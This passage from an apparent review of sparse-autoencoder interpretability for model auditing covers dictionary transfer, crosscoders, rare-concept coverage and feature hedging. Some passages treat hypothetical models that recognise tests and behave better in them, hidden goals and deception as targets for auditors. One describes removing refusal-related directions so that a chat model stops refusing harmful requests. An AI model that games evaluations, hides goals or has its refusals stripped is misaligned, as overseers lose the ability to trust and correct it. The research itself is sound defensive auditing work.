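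To test copying fairly, researchers could train two SAEs from scratch at the destination with different seeds, and a third starting from a copy. Suppose the first two share 42% of their latents. If the third also shares about 42% with each of them, this measure detects no loss from copying. If it shares only 30%, the gap of 12 percentage points may be a real loss, and researchers could check which features it involves. Ghilardi and colleagues don't report such a baseline. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained with different seeds generally differed less in deeper layers, so differences between seeds would not explain why the copies became less similar with depth. But the copies were made for a Pythia model, and some of Gerasimov and colleagues' Pythia results didn't follow this pattern.

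### Using a base model's dictionary on a chat model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on instructions and conversations. SAEs for base models are easier to find, so auditors may be tempted to use them on chat models.

A dictionary copied from another model often works well on average. An SAE trained on one layer of the base version of Mistral-7B raises the chat version's cross-entropy by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. But these figures exclude a small group of tokens, under 1% of the total, where activations are unusually large. These are mostly the marker at the start of a text and line breaks. When they are included, the share of the chat model's variance that the base SAE explains falls from 61% to 32%. Training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens raises this to 65%, close to the 69% for the SAE trained from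 scratch on 800 million.

That saves more than 99%, but a feature that fires on one token in a million would appear only about five times in the extra training text. The test also used text from the Pile rather than conversations, and that text may contain little of what the chat model learned.

Some models change too much for an unchanged SAE to work. In the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, the weights of the base and chat models are unusually far apart, and the base SAE raises the chat model's cross-entropy by 6.99, compared with 0.06 for the chat model's own SAE. The base SAE also fails on a variant further trained on Python code, where its explained variance falls from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than guessing the average activation. For a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, the cross-entropy increase hardly changes, from 0.15 to 0.16. Comparing activations before and after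 fine-tuning can help predict these failures. Their average cosine similarity is 0.67 for the Python model and 0.96 for the mathematics model.

An SAE can also transfer well between two models and still perform poorly on both. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) applied a Gemma Scope SAE to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It raised cross-entropy by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. These increases are similar, so the SAE clearly transfers, but both are large.

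Its latents were still useful. Farrell and colleagues picked latents that fired much more on biosecurity text than on Wikipedia articles, and set them to negative values whenever they fired in the chat model. Doing this to ten latents left the model unable to answer many biosecurity questions it had previously got right, although it also lost some unrelated knowledge. The model presumably learned its biology before it became a chat model, so one would expect an old dictionary to cover such features.

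### Does fine-tuning create new features?

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model's existing features fire, in which case a base model's dictionary would miss little. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. FVU rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed as well. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much text, so the gap would probably have been larger with equal training.

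Fine-tuning changed which latents were active. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. On such a token, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The base SAE still reconstructed these chat activations reasonably well, so Galichin and colleagues describe the change as existing features firing in new places.

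They then tested this on refusal, a behaviour that matters for safety and that the base model largely lacks. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave a direction that controls whether the model refuses. They looked for latents of the base SAE that fired more on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

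With 64 latents, the combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing the combination from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction did. Adding it to harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. When the researchers instead chose the 64 latents by their activity in the base model, the similarity was 0.34 and the effects were much weaker. The two sets had only 5 latents in common.

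The base dictionary therefore contains directions that matter for refusal. It's less clear that refusal is made up of features the base model already had. The best combination of 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach a similarity of only about √(64/2,304) = 0.17, so 0.51 is well above chance, but it still leaves 1 − 0.51², or 74%, of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. The rest may belong to base-dictionary latents outside the chosen 64, or to something that fine-tuning added. We can't tell which from good average reconstruction.

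The experiment also shows how hard it would be to notice refusal in a list of latents. The latent that responded most to harmful requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. The researchers could find the other 63 because they knew which behaviour to look for and had sets of harmful and harmless requests to compare, whereas an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour would have neither that knowledge nor those sets.

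Copying a dictionary's labels along with its weights saves the work of writing and checking them again, but the labels can be incomplete even if the new model has no new features. A label written from the base model's activity describes the text on which the latent fired in that model. If the latent also fires on harmful requests in the new model, the label omits that change.

### Compressed and larger models

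Compression is an easier case. Pruning, one form of compression, sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run, and common methods need no further training. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models.

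The original SAEs did only slightly worse than the new ones overall, and sometimes did better. When SAE reconstructions replaced the output activations of one attention step in Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE scored 0.852 for preserving the model's output and the new SAE scored 0.824. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the SAEs themselves, and removing a quarter of an SAE's weights usually lowered its similarity and explained-variance scores by only 2% to 5%.

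This kind of pruning involves no training, so there is little reason to expect new features, but it could damage rare ones. It keeps weights that are large and whose inputs are strong on a small sample of text, here 128 passages from the web. A weight that matters only for some rare behaviour may look unimportant on that sample. The pruned model might then lack a feature that the dictionary still labels, and the average scores would not reveal the loss. The experiments did not cover quantization, the other common form of compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

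Researchers can even move a dictionary between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit an affine map between the residual streams of a small and a large model, then use it to convert the small model's SAE weights to the large model's dimensions. Starting from these weights can cut the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by about 50%. They also found noticeable differences in how features for meaning and features for text structure transferred, so an average over all features may hide a group that transfers badly. The larger model may also have abilities that the smaller one lacks, and the transferred SAE starts with no latents for them.

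### Why a fine-tuned model is the hard case for an audit

Auditors usually examine models after fine-tuning, and often want to know what the fine-tuning changed. A base model's dictionary includes no latents learned from those changes. If fine-tuning has taught a model to recognise tests and behave better in them, the base model's SAE, used unchanged, may leave the new feature in its reconstruction error or represent it as a mixture of harmless old latents.

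Fine-tuning the SAE helps only if the training text activates the new feature. A few million tokens of general web text may contain no conversations that look like tests. Training from scratch on the same text would have the same problem, so the choice of text can matter as much as the choice of starting weights. Even suitable text may not be enough. In Google DeepMind's experiment on detecting harmful intent, extra training on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the performance that the probe lost on unfamiliar prompts when it used the SAE.

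Most of the good results for transfer concern what the source and destination share, such as grammar, general knowledge and ordinary web text. These results justify using an old dictionary to study those things in a new model, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has learned nothing dangerous since the dictionary was made.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Researchers can look directly for what fine-tuning changed by training a crosscoder on both models. This crosscoder takes activations from one layer of each model on the same token, instead of from several layers of one model. In the usual form, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) builds on, the two models have separate encoders and decoders but share one list of latents. A latent whose decoder vector is long for the fine-tuned model and close to zero for the base model appears to be something that fine-tuning added.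 Galichin and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of this kind, which found latents for using tools and for apologising in models trained to follow instructions.

In 2025, researchers found that such latents can be artefacts of the penalty used in training. A crosscoder usually pays for each active latent in proportion to the length of its direction in each model. Suppose that a feature has strength a in one model, and that the latent contributes u towards rebuilding it. The part of the loss that depends on u is

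(a − u)² + λu

which is smallest when u = a − λ/2, or when u = 0 if a is less than λ/2. Take λ = 1 and a feature with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds it with strength 2.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The latent now looks new, although the feature was in the base model all along.

The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One latent with a direction in each model gets the same penalty as two latents with one direction each, because the lengths add up to the same total. The crosscoder may therefore learn one latent that seems to belong only to the base model and another that seems to belong only to the chat model. A TopK rule removes both incentives, since it doesn't penalize length and a split feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Another check is to add the supposedly new direction to the base model's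 reconstruction, in proportion to the latent's value. If the error falls, the base model already had at least part of the feature.

These artefacts are false alarms, which waste an auditor's time but don't hide anything by themselves. Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, using a shared latent for something that exists in only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to prevent this by dividing the dictionary in advance into latents for the first model, the second model and both. A comparison of a Qwen model with a Llama model reserved 5% of the dictionary for features found in only one of them. It found a latent in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism.

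The paper reports that reserving part of the dictionary for each model isolates the features unique to that model better than an ordinary crosscoder does. But the size of the reserved parts is a guess. If the models differ in only a few ways, the spare latents may learn features that both models share, and if they differ in many ways, there may be too few reserved latents to capture the differences.

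Training a crosscoder takes about as much compute as training separate SAEs, so it doesn't save compute the way copying a dictionary does. It also needs access to the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have. It can find only differences that appear in its training text. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to one unusual phrase, and that phrase never occurs in the text, the two models' activations may be almost the same throughout, and no latent will form for the reaction.

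## How rare must a concept be before a small dictionary misses it?

The best available measurement, from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, suggests that a dictionary has an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that appears once in N tokens, where N is the number of alive latents. In later studies, SAEs also tended to miss rare concepts, but width was not the only factor.

### The measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet

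In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, the researchers used three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that were most active on the last token.
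2. Sonnet wrote a description of what each of these latents responds to.
3. A person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists that gave Feynman as an example failed, but one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

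A more systematic test covered 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings. The test compared how often that word appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data with whether the SAEs had a latent for the concept. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the threshold frequency was similar in all four categories.

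In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

The shares of dead latents that Templeton and colleagues report give these thresholds:

| Latents | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a latent at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
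| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually with the concept's frequency, so these are not sharp cut-offs. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide, which is the main reason to think the rule might extend to other widths.

If it does, a dictionary with 65,536 alive latents has an even chance of including a concept that appears once in about 65,000 tokens (roughly 50,000 words, the length of a short novel). Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion alive latents for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

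### Why the threshold depends on width

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain the link with a simple model. Every feature is either on or off, and no two features interfere. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears, while a feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty λ. Giving a latent to a feature with frequency p therefore lowers the average loss by

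p(1 − λ)

The loss is lowest when the N latents represent the N most common features, so the threshold is the frequency of the Nth most common feature. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features may follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. The threshold would then be proportional to 1/N, which is what they observed.

How far the threshold moves with dictionary width depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank. Michaud and colleagues found that in two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the firing frequency of the nth most active latent fell in proportion to n^(−0.57) in one and n^(−0.74) in the other. If features follow the same pattern, doubling the width reaches features only 1.5 to 1.7 times rarer, instead of twice as rare. But these exponents cover only latents ranked between 100 and 10,000, and a latent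 may fire more or less often than the feature it is meant to match.

### What a narrower dictionary gives up

The rule gives a rough idea of which concepts a smaller dictionary loses. In the Group-SAE experiments on Pythia-1B, the full-width SAEs had 32,768 latents and the narrower ones had 12,288. If all the latents were alive, the threshold frequency would rise from once in 33,000 tokens to once in 12,000. The narrower SAEs would mostly lose concepts that occur at rates between those two.

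A concept that appears once in a million tokens is far below both thresholds, so an auditor would probably not find it with either dictionary. Shrinking a small dictionary further therefore mostly loses moderately rare concepts, because most of the very rare ones were already missing. A dictionary shared by several layers should have a higher threshold than a separate one of the same width, since its latents have to cover more features.

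Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of all the features at the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature at every layer would take much more compute than training the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) likewise assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features to find. Their benchmark of artificial activations, *SynthSAEBench*, has 16,384 known features, so they recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents.

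### Where the rule may not hold

The measurement covers one layer of one model, and every concept in it has a one-word name. The word count was also crude. It matched a name only when there was a space on either side, so it missed names followed by a comma and counted the verb "lead" as the metal.

Auditors often look for concepts whose frequency can't be measured by counting a single word. Suppose a feature for "this conversation is a test" stays on throughout any conversation that looks like a test. If one conversation in 10,000 does, and all conversations are about the same length, the feature is on for one token in 10,000, even if the word "test" never appears. A dictionary of moderate width could then include it. But the SAEs for Sonnet were trained on text without any conversations in the format used to fine-tune the model, and the feature might hardly ever fire on such text. The frequency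 that matters is the one in the SAE's training text, which may be very different from the one in deployment.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the SAE's training data from that of the model's. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet may not have formed a distinct feature for a rare element, or the SAE may have seen too few examples to learn it. Better training text for the SAE would help only in the second case.

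The training method can also change how rare a concept must be before a dictionary of a given width misses it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, with one latent per feature. Its proposed training method, BeFOND, recovered more features than the standard designs in every frequency group, from the most common fifth to the rarest. Adjusting the standard designs to keep more latents alive also helped with rare features. The frequency comparison used a single random seed, and the methods were not all equally sparse.

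A wider dictionary may also lack something that a narrower one has. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 22 safety-relevant latents from the dictionary with a million latents and finds related ones for only 7 of them in the dictionary with 34 million. The matching is one person's judgement, and SAEs differ even between random seeds, but an auditor who keeps only the widest dictionary may lose something useful.

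The link between a concept's frequency and its recovery is better supported than the exact threshold, and it also appears in image models. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs trained on 56,300 photographs of fish had latents that matched common body parts well, but rare parts were much harder to find. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the latent that best matched "purple underparts" brought up four pictures of birds, none of which had purple underparts.

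### Do curved features use up the latents?

Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Days of the week, for example, can form a loop. An SAE can cover such a loop with a few latents or with many, each responding to a shorter stretch. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. If the circle represents a very common feature, adding another latent to it may reduce the loss more than adding one for a rare feature.

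Their model describes this competition with two numbers. The frequency of the nth most common feature falls as n^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a curved feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features in the dictionary grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up so many of the latents. At that simulation's frequencies, the rarest feature it found was about 190 times as common as the rarest it would have found without the curved feature.

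Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, but their evidence suggests they don't. Real features vary in strength, which places activations at different distances from the centre of the circle. When the artificial data included this variation, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also had few latents with almost identical directions, and we would expect more if many latents were covering the same curve.

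Their estimate of α also looks too high. They infer a value of 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing frequencies of Google's latents, but their formula gives α = −0.43 for an exponent of −0.57 and α = −0.26 for an exponent of −0.74. Since β is positive, it would then always exceed α, and curved features would not crowd out the rest. This assumes that the latents' frequencies reflect those of the features.

Research on a real language model suggests a milder version of the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each curved concept over many more latents than the concept has dimensions, and these latents were partly redundant. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that carried information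 about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure whether rare concepts lost their latents as a result.

### Can other latents express a missing concept?

A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". The dictionary may reconstruct the 40% of London boroughs without their own latent in this way, and Sonnet itself may represent some of them as combinations.

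This reply works when the auditor already knows the concept and has examples of it, because the auditor can then look for latents that respond to those examples and use those latents together. The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which combined 64 latents, worked this way.

Combining latents helps much less when the auditor is reading through them to find out what the model represents. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has about 2 billion possible pairs and 47 trillion sets of three, none of them labeled. The labels of individual latents can also be too vague, even when combined. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together fit Buffalo as well as New York City. For a model planning to deceive, the two labels might be "making a plan" and "false statement", and these would also fit a model helping someone write a crime novel.

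Combinations of latents can also be incomplete. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests them on photographs of common objects using F1, a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A linear classifier trained with labels on the original activations scored about 0.998, while the best combinations scored 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier had more help from the labels. But the paper also finds that a combination may detect an unfamiliar concept accurately while covering only part of it.

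Bhalla and colleagues partly avoid the problem of searching by grouping latents without naming a concept first. They sort the latents by measuring which tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. On Llama-3.1 8B, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one they had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They still describe the method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. It probably works least well for rare concepts, since a concept that appears only a few times in the sample gives little evidence about which latents belong together.

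### Training on chosen text

Researchers can make the concept more common in the training text instead of making the dictionary wider. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens of general text, always within a topic that makes up a thousandth of that text. Within the topic, it appears once in 10,000 tokens. If the frequency rule applies to the SAE's own training data, a dictionary with 65,536 alive latents would probably miss the concept when trained on general text but include it when trained only on the topic. If the training text mixed the two, the topic would need to make up about 15% of it for the concept to reach the threshold.

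Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report a test of the mixed approach. The dictionary with 34 million latents had few that were specific to biological weapons. The closest were about resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the latents most useful for recognising harmful biology prompts included one about modifying pathogens and another about dispersing viral particles. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary, but it suggests that Sonnet already had features that the SAE had failed to learn from its original training data.

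Auditors may have little text on the topic they care about. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith use a small sample to search a larger collection for more. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar material from general web text. They then fine-tuned an existing Gemma 2B SAE (16,384 latents) on this material to make what they call a specialised SAE. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by matching words, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

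One test for rare concepts took the ten output tokens that each latent makes most likely and counted how many of the words in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare words than an SAE fine-tuned on general web text, and many of them were physics terms. This measure is closer to what an auditor needs than an average reconstruction score, though a latent that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily detect the concept behind it.

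The researchers also tested specialised SAEs on a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They knew in advance that gender was the problem, and switching off the latents that represented it made the classifier rely more on the profession itself. Accuracy for the worst-performing group was 12.5% higher with a specialised SAE than with a general one.

Training an SAE on a single subject from the start can also work. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general SAEs of the same width, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. Some of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, while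 examples from Google's SAEs included latents for "often" and "get".

The results of O'Neill and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that medicine requires. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens of medical text would appear only about 50 times in their training data. Google's SAEs also had no special training on text laid out as exam questions, so the format may explain part of the gap.

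Fine-tuning a general dictionary on a narrow subject can make it worse on other text. Koriagin and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their own method, which adds a small second SAE. On speeches from United Nations debates, full fine-tuning raised explained variance from about 0.69 to 0.85, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. The second SAE reached 0.77 on the speeches and left the general score unchanged. The researchers also used three such additions at once, for chemistry, Russian and the debates, with almost no loss on general text. Each addition trained on a billion tokens, so the saving comes from its small number of latents, not from using less text. These scores don't measure how many rare concepts the additions captured.

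### What the auditor has to suspect first

All of these methods require someone to choose a topic. This is less demanding than training a linear probe, because a specialised SAE needs text on the topic but no labels. The SAE can still reveal something unexpected within that topic. For example, an auditor worried about biological weapons doesn't have to guess which part of the subject the model is best at.

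If the auditor can name the concept and collect labelled examples, a probe will usually need fewer resources than an SAE and may be more accurate, as it was in Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent. The case for an SAE is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. *Position* (2025) argues in its full title for using SAEs to discover unknowns. Training an SAE on text chosen for one subject gives more detail on that subject but gives up some of the ability to find unknowns.

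For well-known dangers, this may be a good trade-off. Auditors can list topics such as weapons, hacking and fraud before they see the model, and train an addition for each. A hidden goal is harder, because its subject could be anything. Deception is also hard to cover because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A dictionary trained on stories and articles about deception may gain many latents for that topic but still have none for what the model computes when it misleads a user.

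## What happens to concepts that a dictionary has no room to separate?

A dictionary with too few latents leaves some concepts out. It may also use one latent for several related concepts, or mix part of a missing concept into the latents for others that tend to occur with it. A wider dictionary merges and mixes concepts less, but its general latents are more likely to stop firing on particular cases. So a latent with a sensible label can mislead an auditor whether the dictionary is narrow or wide.

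### One latent becomes eleven

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with 1 million latents, had one latent for San Francisco. The one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each more specific than the original. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest one. Extra latents can therefore split a concept the dictionary already covers or add a new one.

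In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask give a similar example from GPT-2 small. An SAE with 768 latents has one for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

After a split, the general concept may have no latent of its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The model may still use the general concept of punctuation, but the dictionary now contains its direction only as part of each specific latent's direction.

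Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent labelled "deception", which fires on scams, on bluffing at cards and on a model misleading its user. If the third is rare, an auditor reading the latent's examples will see mostly scams and card games. A wide dictionary may have a separate latent for each, which would be more informative. But an auditor who finds only the scam latent and switches it off will leave the other two working. These examples are hypothetical, since none of the studies in this section tested a latent for deception.

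### Which latents carry new information?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to separate the two effects of width. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning it mostly represents information the smaller SAE already has.

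They then inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. A latent with new information should reduce the smaller SAE's error, while one that repeats existing information should increase it, because the reconstruction now counts that information twice. Bussmann and Leask report these results for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

| Latents of the larger SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
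|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

43% of the larger dictionary's latents were novel, and adding all 657 of them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE (cosine similarity 0.35) fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's error is 13% higher.

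Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, but they can replace the latents they resemble. This usually lowers the number of active latents, because the larger SAE needs fewer of them to describe the same information. Its extra latents also make the description more complete.

The count of novel latents probably overstates the effect of width. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same width can fail to match on more than half of their latents when only the random seed differs. Some latents from a second 768-latent SAE might therefore also have reduced the first one's error. Without this same-width control, no one can say how many latents a narrower dictionary loses because it is narrower.

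Some latents in large dictionaries also combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two have to be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so training a wide SAE for sparsity can favour a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents.

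A meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, can test whether a latent combines several concepts. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on a 49,152-latent SAE, rebuilt each direction from about four of its own latents and explained 55% of the variance. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

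Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of basic features, and suggest trying several widths for the task at hand. A reader of the original post similarly argues that at any one width, some features are already split too finely while others are still too rare to have a latent.

### Why a crowded dictionary mixes features

When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, part of that feature can end up in the latent for a correlated feature instead of in the reconstruction error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that training can mix features this way because it lowers the error, and they call this hedging.

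Their simplest example has two features and a dictionary with only one latent. The features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Feature 1 fires alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%. Neither fires on the remaining 60%. Feature 2 never fires alone, just as a text can't mention a dog without mentioning an animal.

Let u = (u₁, u₂) be the latent's direction, also of length 1, and let the encoder and decoder both use it. The SAE rebuilds an activation x as (x·u)u, so its squared error is

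‖x‖² − (x·u)²

The average of the first term is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, whatever the latent's direction. Feature 1 is on for 40% of inputs, feature 2 for 10% and both together for 10%, so the average of the second term is

0.4u₁² + 0.2u₁u₂ + 0.1u₂²

The error is smallest where this expression is largest, which is at the top eigenvector of the matrix [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]. That direction is about (0.957, 0.290), and the expression there equals 0.430. Comparing this latent with one that represents feature 1 alone shows where the gain comes from:

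| Latent's direction | Error when feature 1 fires alone | Error when both fire | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Mixed: (0.957, 0.290) | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent reconstructs the common inputs slightly worse and the rarer ones much better, which lowers the average error by 30%. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the mixed latent, even though the pure one matches a feature of the model exactly. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because both latents fire on the same inputs.

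Hedging also occurs when two features are correlated but can each fire alone. A strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this, since a mixed latent fires more often than a pure one. If the features tend not to fire together, the latent takes on a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty doesn't help. When the features were independent, the latent stayed pure, but the SAE's constant offset absorbed part of feature 2. With a latent for each feature, the SAE learned both correctly in the two correlated cases.

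For an auditor, the effect would depend on the missing feature. Suppose that a latent labelled "deception" has a component of 0.957 for deception and one of 0.290 for something else:

- If the other feature is fraud, steering with the latent (adding its direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour) would also push the model towards fraud, by about 0.3 for every unit of deception.
- If it is crime fiction, which often involves deception but can occur without it, the latent would have a score of 0.290 on crime fiction with no deception in it. That is a false alarm unless a threshold removes it.
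- If it is technical documentation, which rarely involves deception, the component would be −0.290. A model that did deceive someone in a piece of documentation would produce a score of 0.667 instead of 0.957, and the latent might lose its place among the k highest.

The missed case worries me most, because it makes the latent weakest where deception is least expected.

### How much hedging is there in a real model?

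In real models, Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, find the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions, and measure how much of that difference lies along the directions of the new latents.
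4. Subtract the amount that would lie along 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part, and the result will be above zero. The test uses decoder directions because absorption mainly changes the encoder of a general latent, so absorption shouldn't affect the result.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers tried dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. It fell substantially as the dictionaries grew, but never reached zero. The layer and the number of active latents mattered much less than the width.

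Some of this fall may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most of the old latents in the larger dictionary may be barely related to any of the new ones, so the average would be low even if a few had changed a lot. The new latents in a wide dictionary are also likely to represent rarer features, which affect the old latents less.

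Chanin and colleagues found an example of hedging by adding one more latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this CSS direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" latent would also have pushed the model towards CSS.

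This result is mildly reassuring about narrower dictionaries. The narrower SAEs in the Group-SAE experiments on Pythia-1B had 12,288 latents, six times the model's dimension, while 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B is less than twice the dimension. The Pythia SAEs were therefore probably outside the range where hedging is worst. A shared dictionary has more features to cover, so it should hedge more than a separate one of the same width, but nobody seems to have measured this.

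### General latents with holes in them

Absorption is nearly the opposite failure. It happens when a specific feature always comes with a general one and both have latents. The general latent stops firing on the specific case, where the specific latent represents both features.

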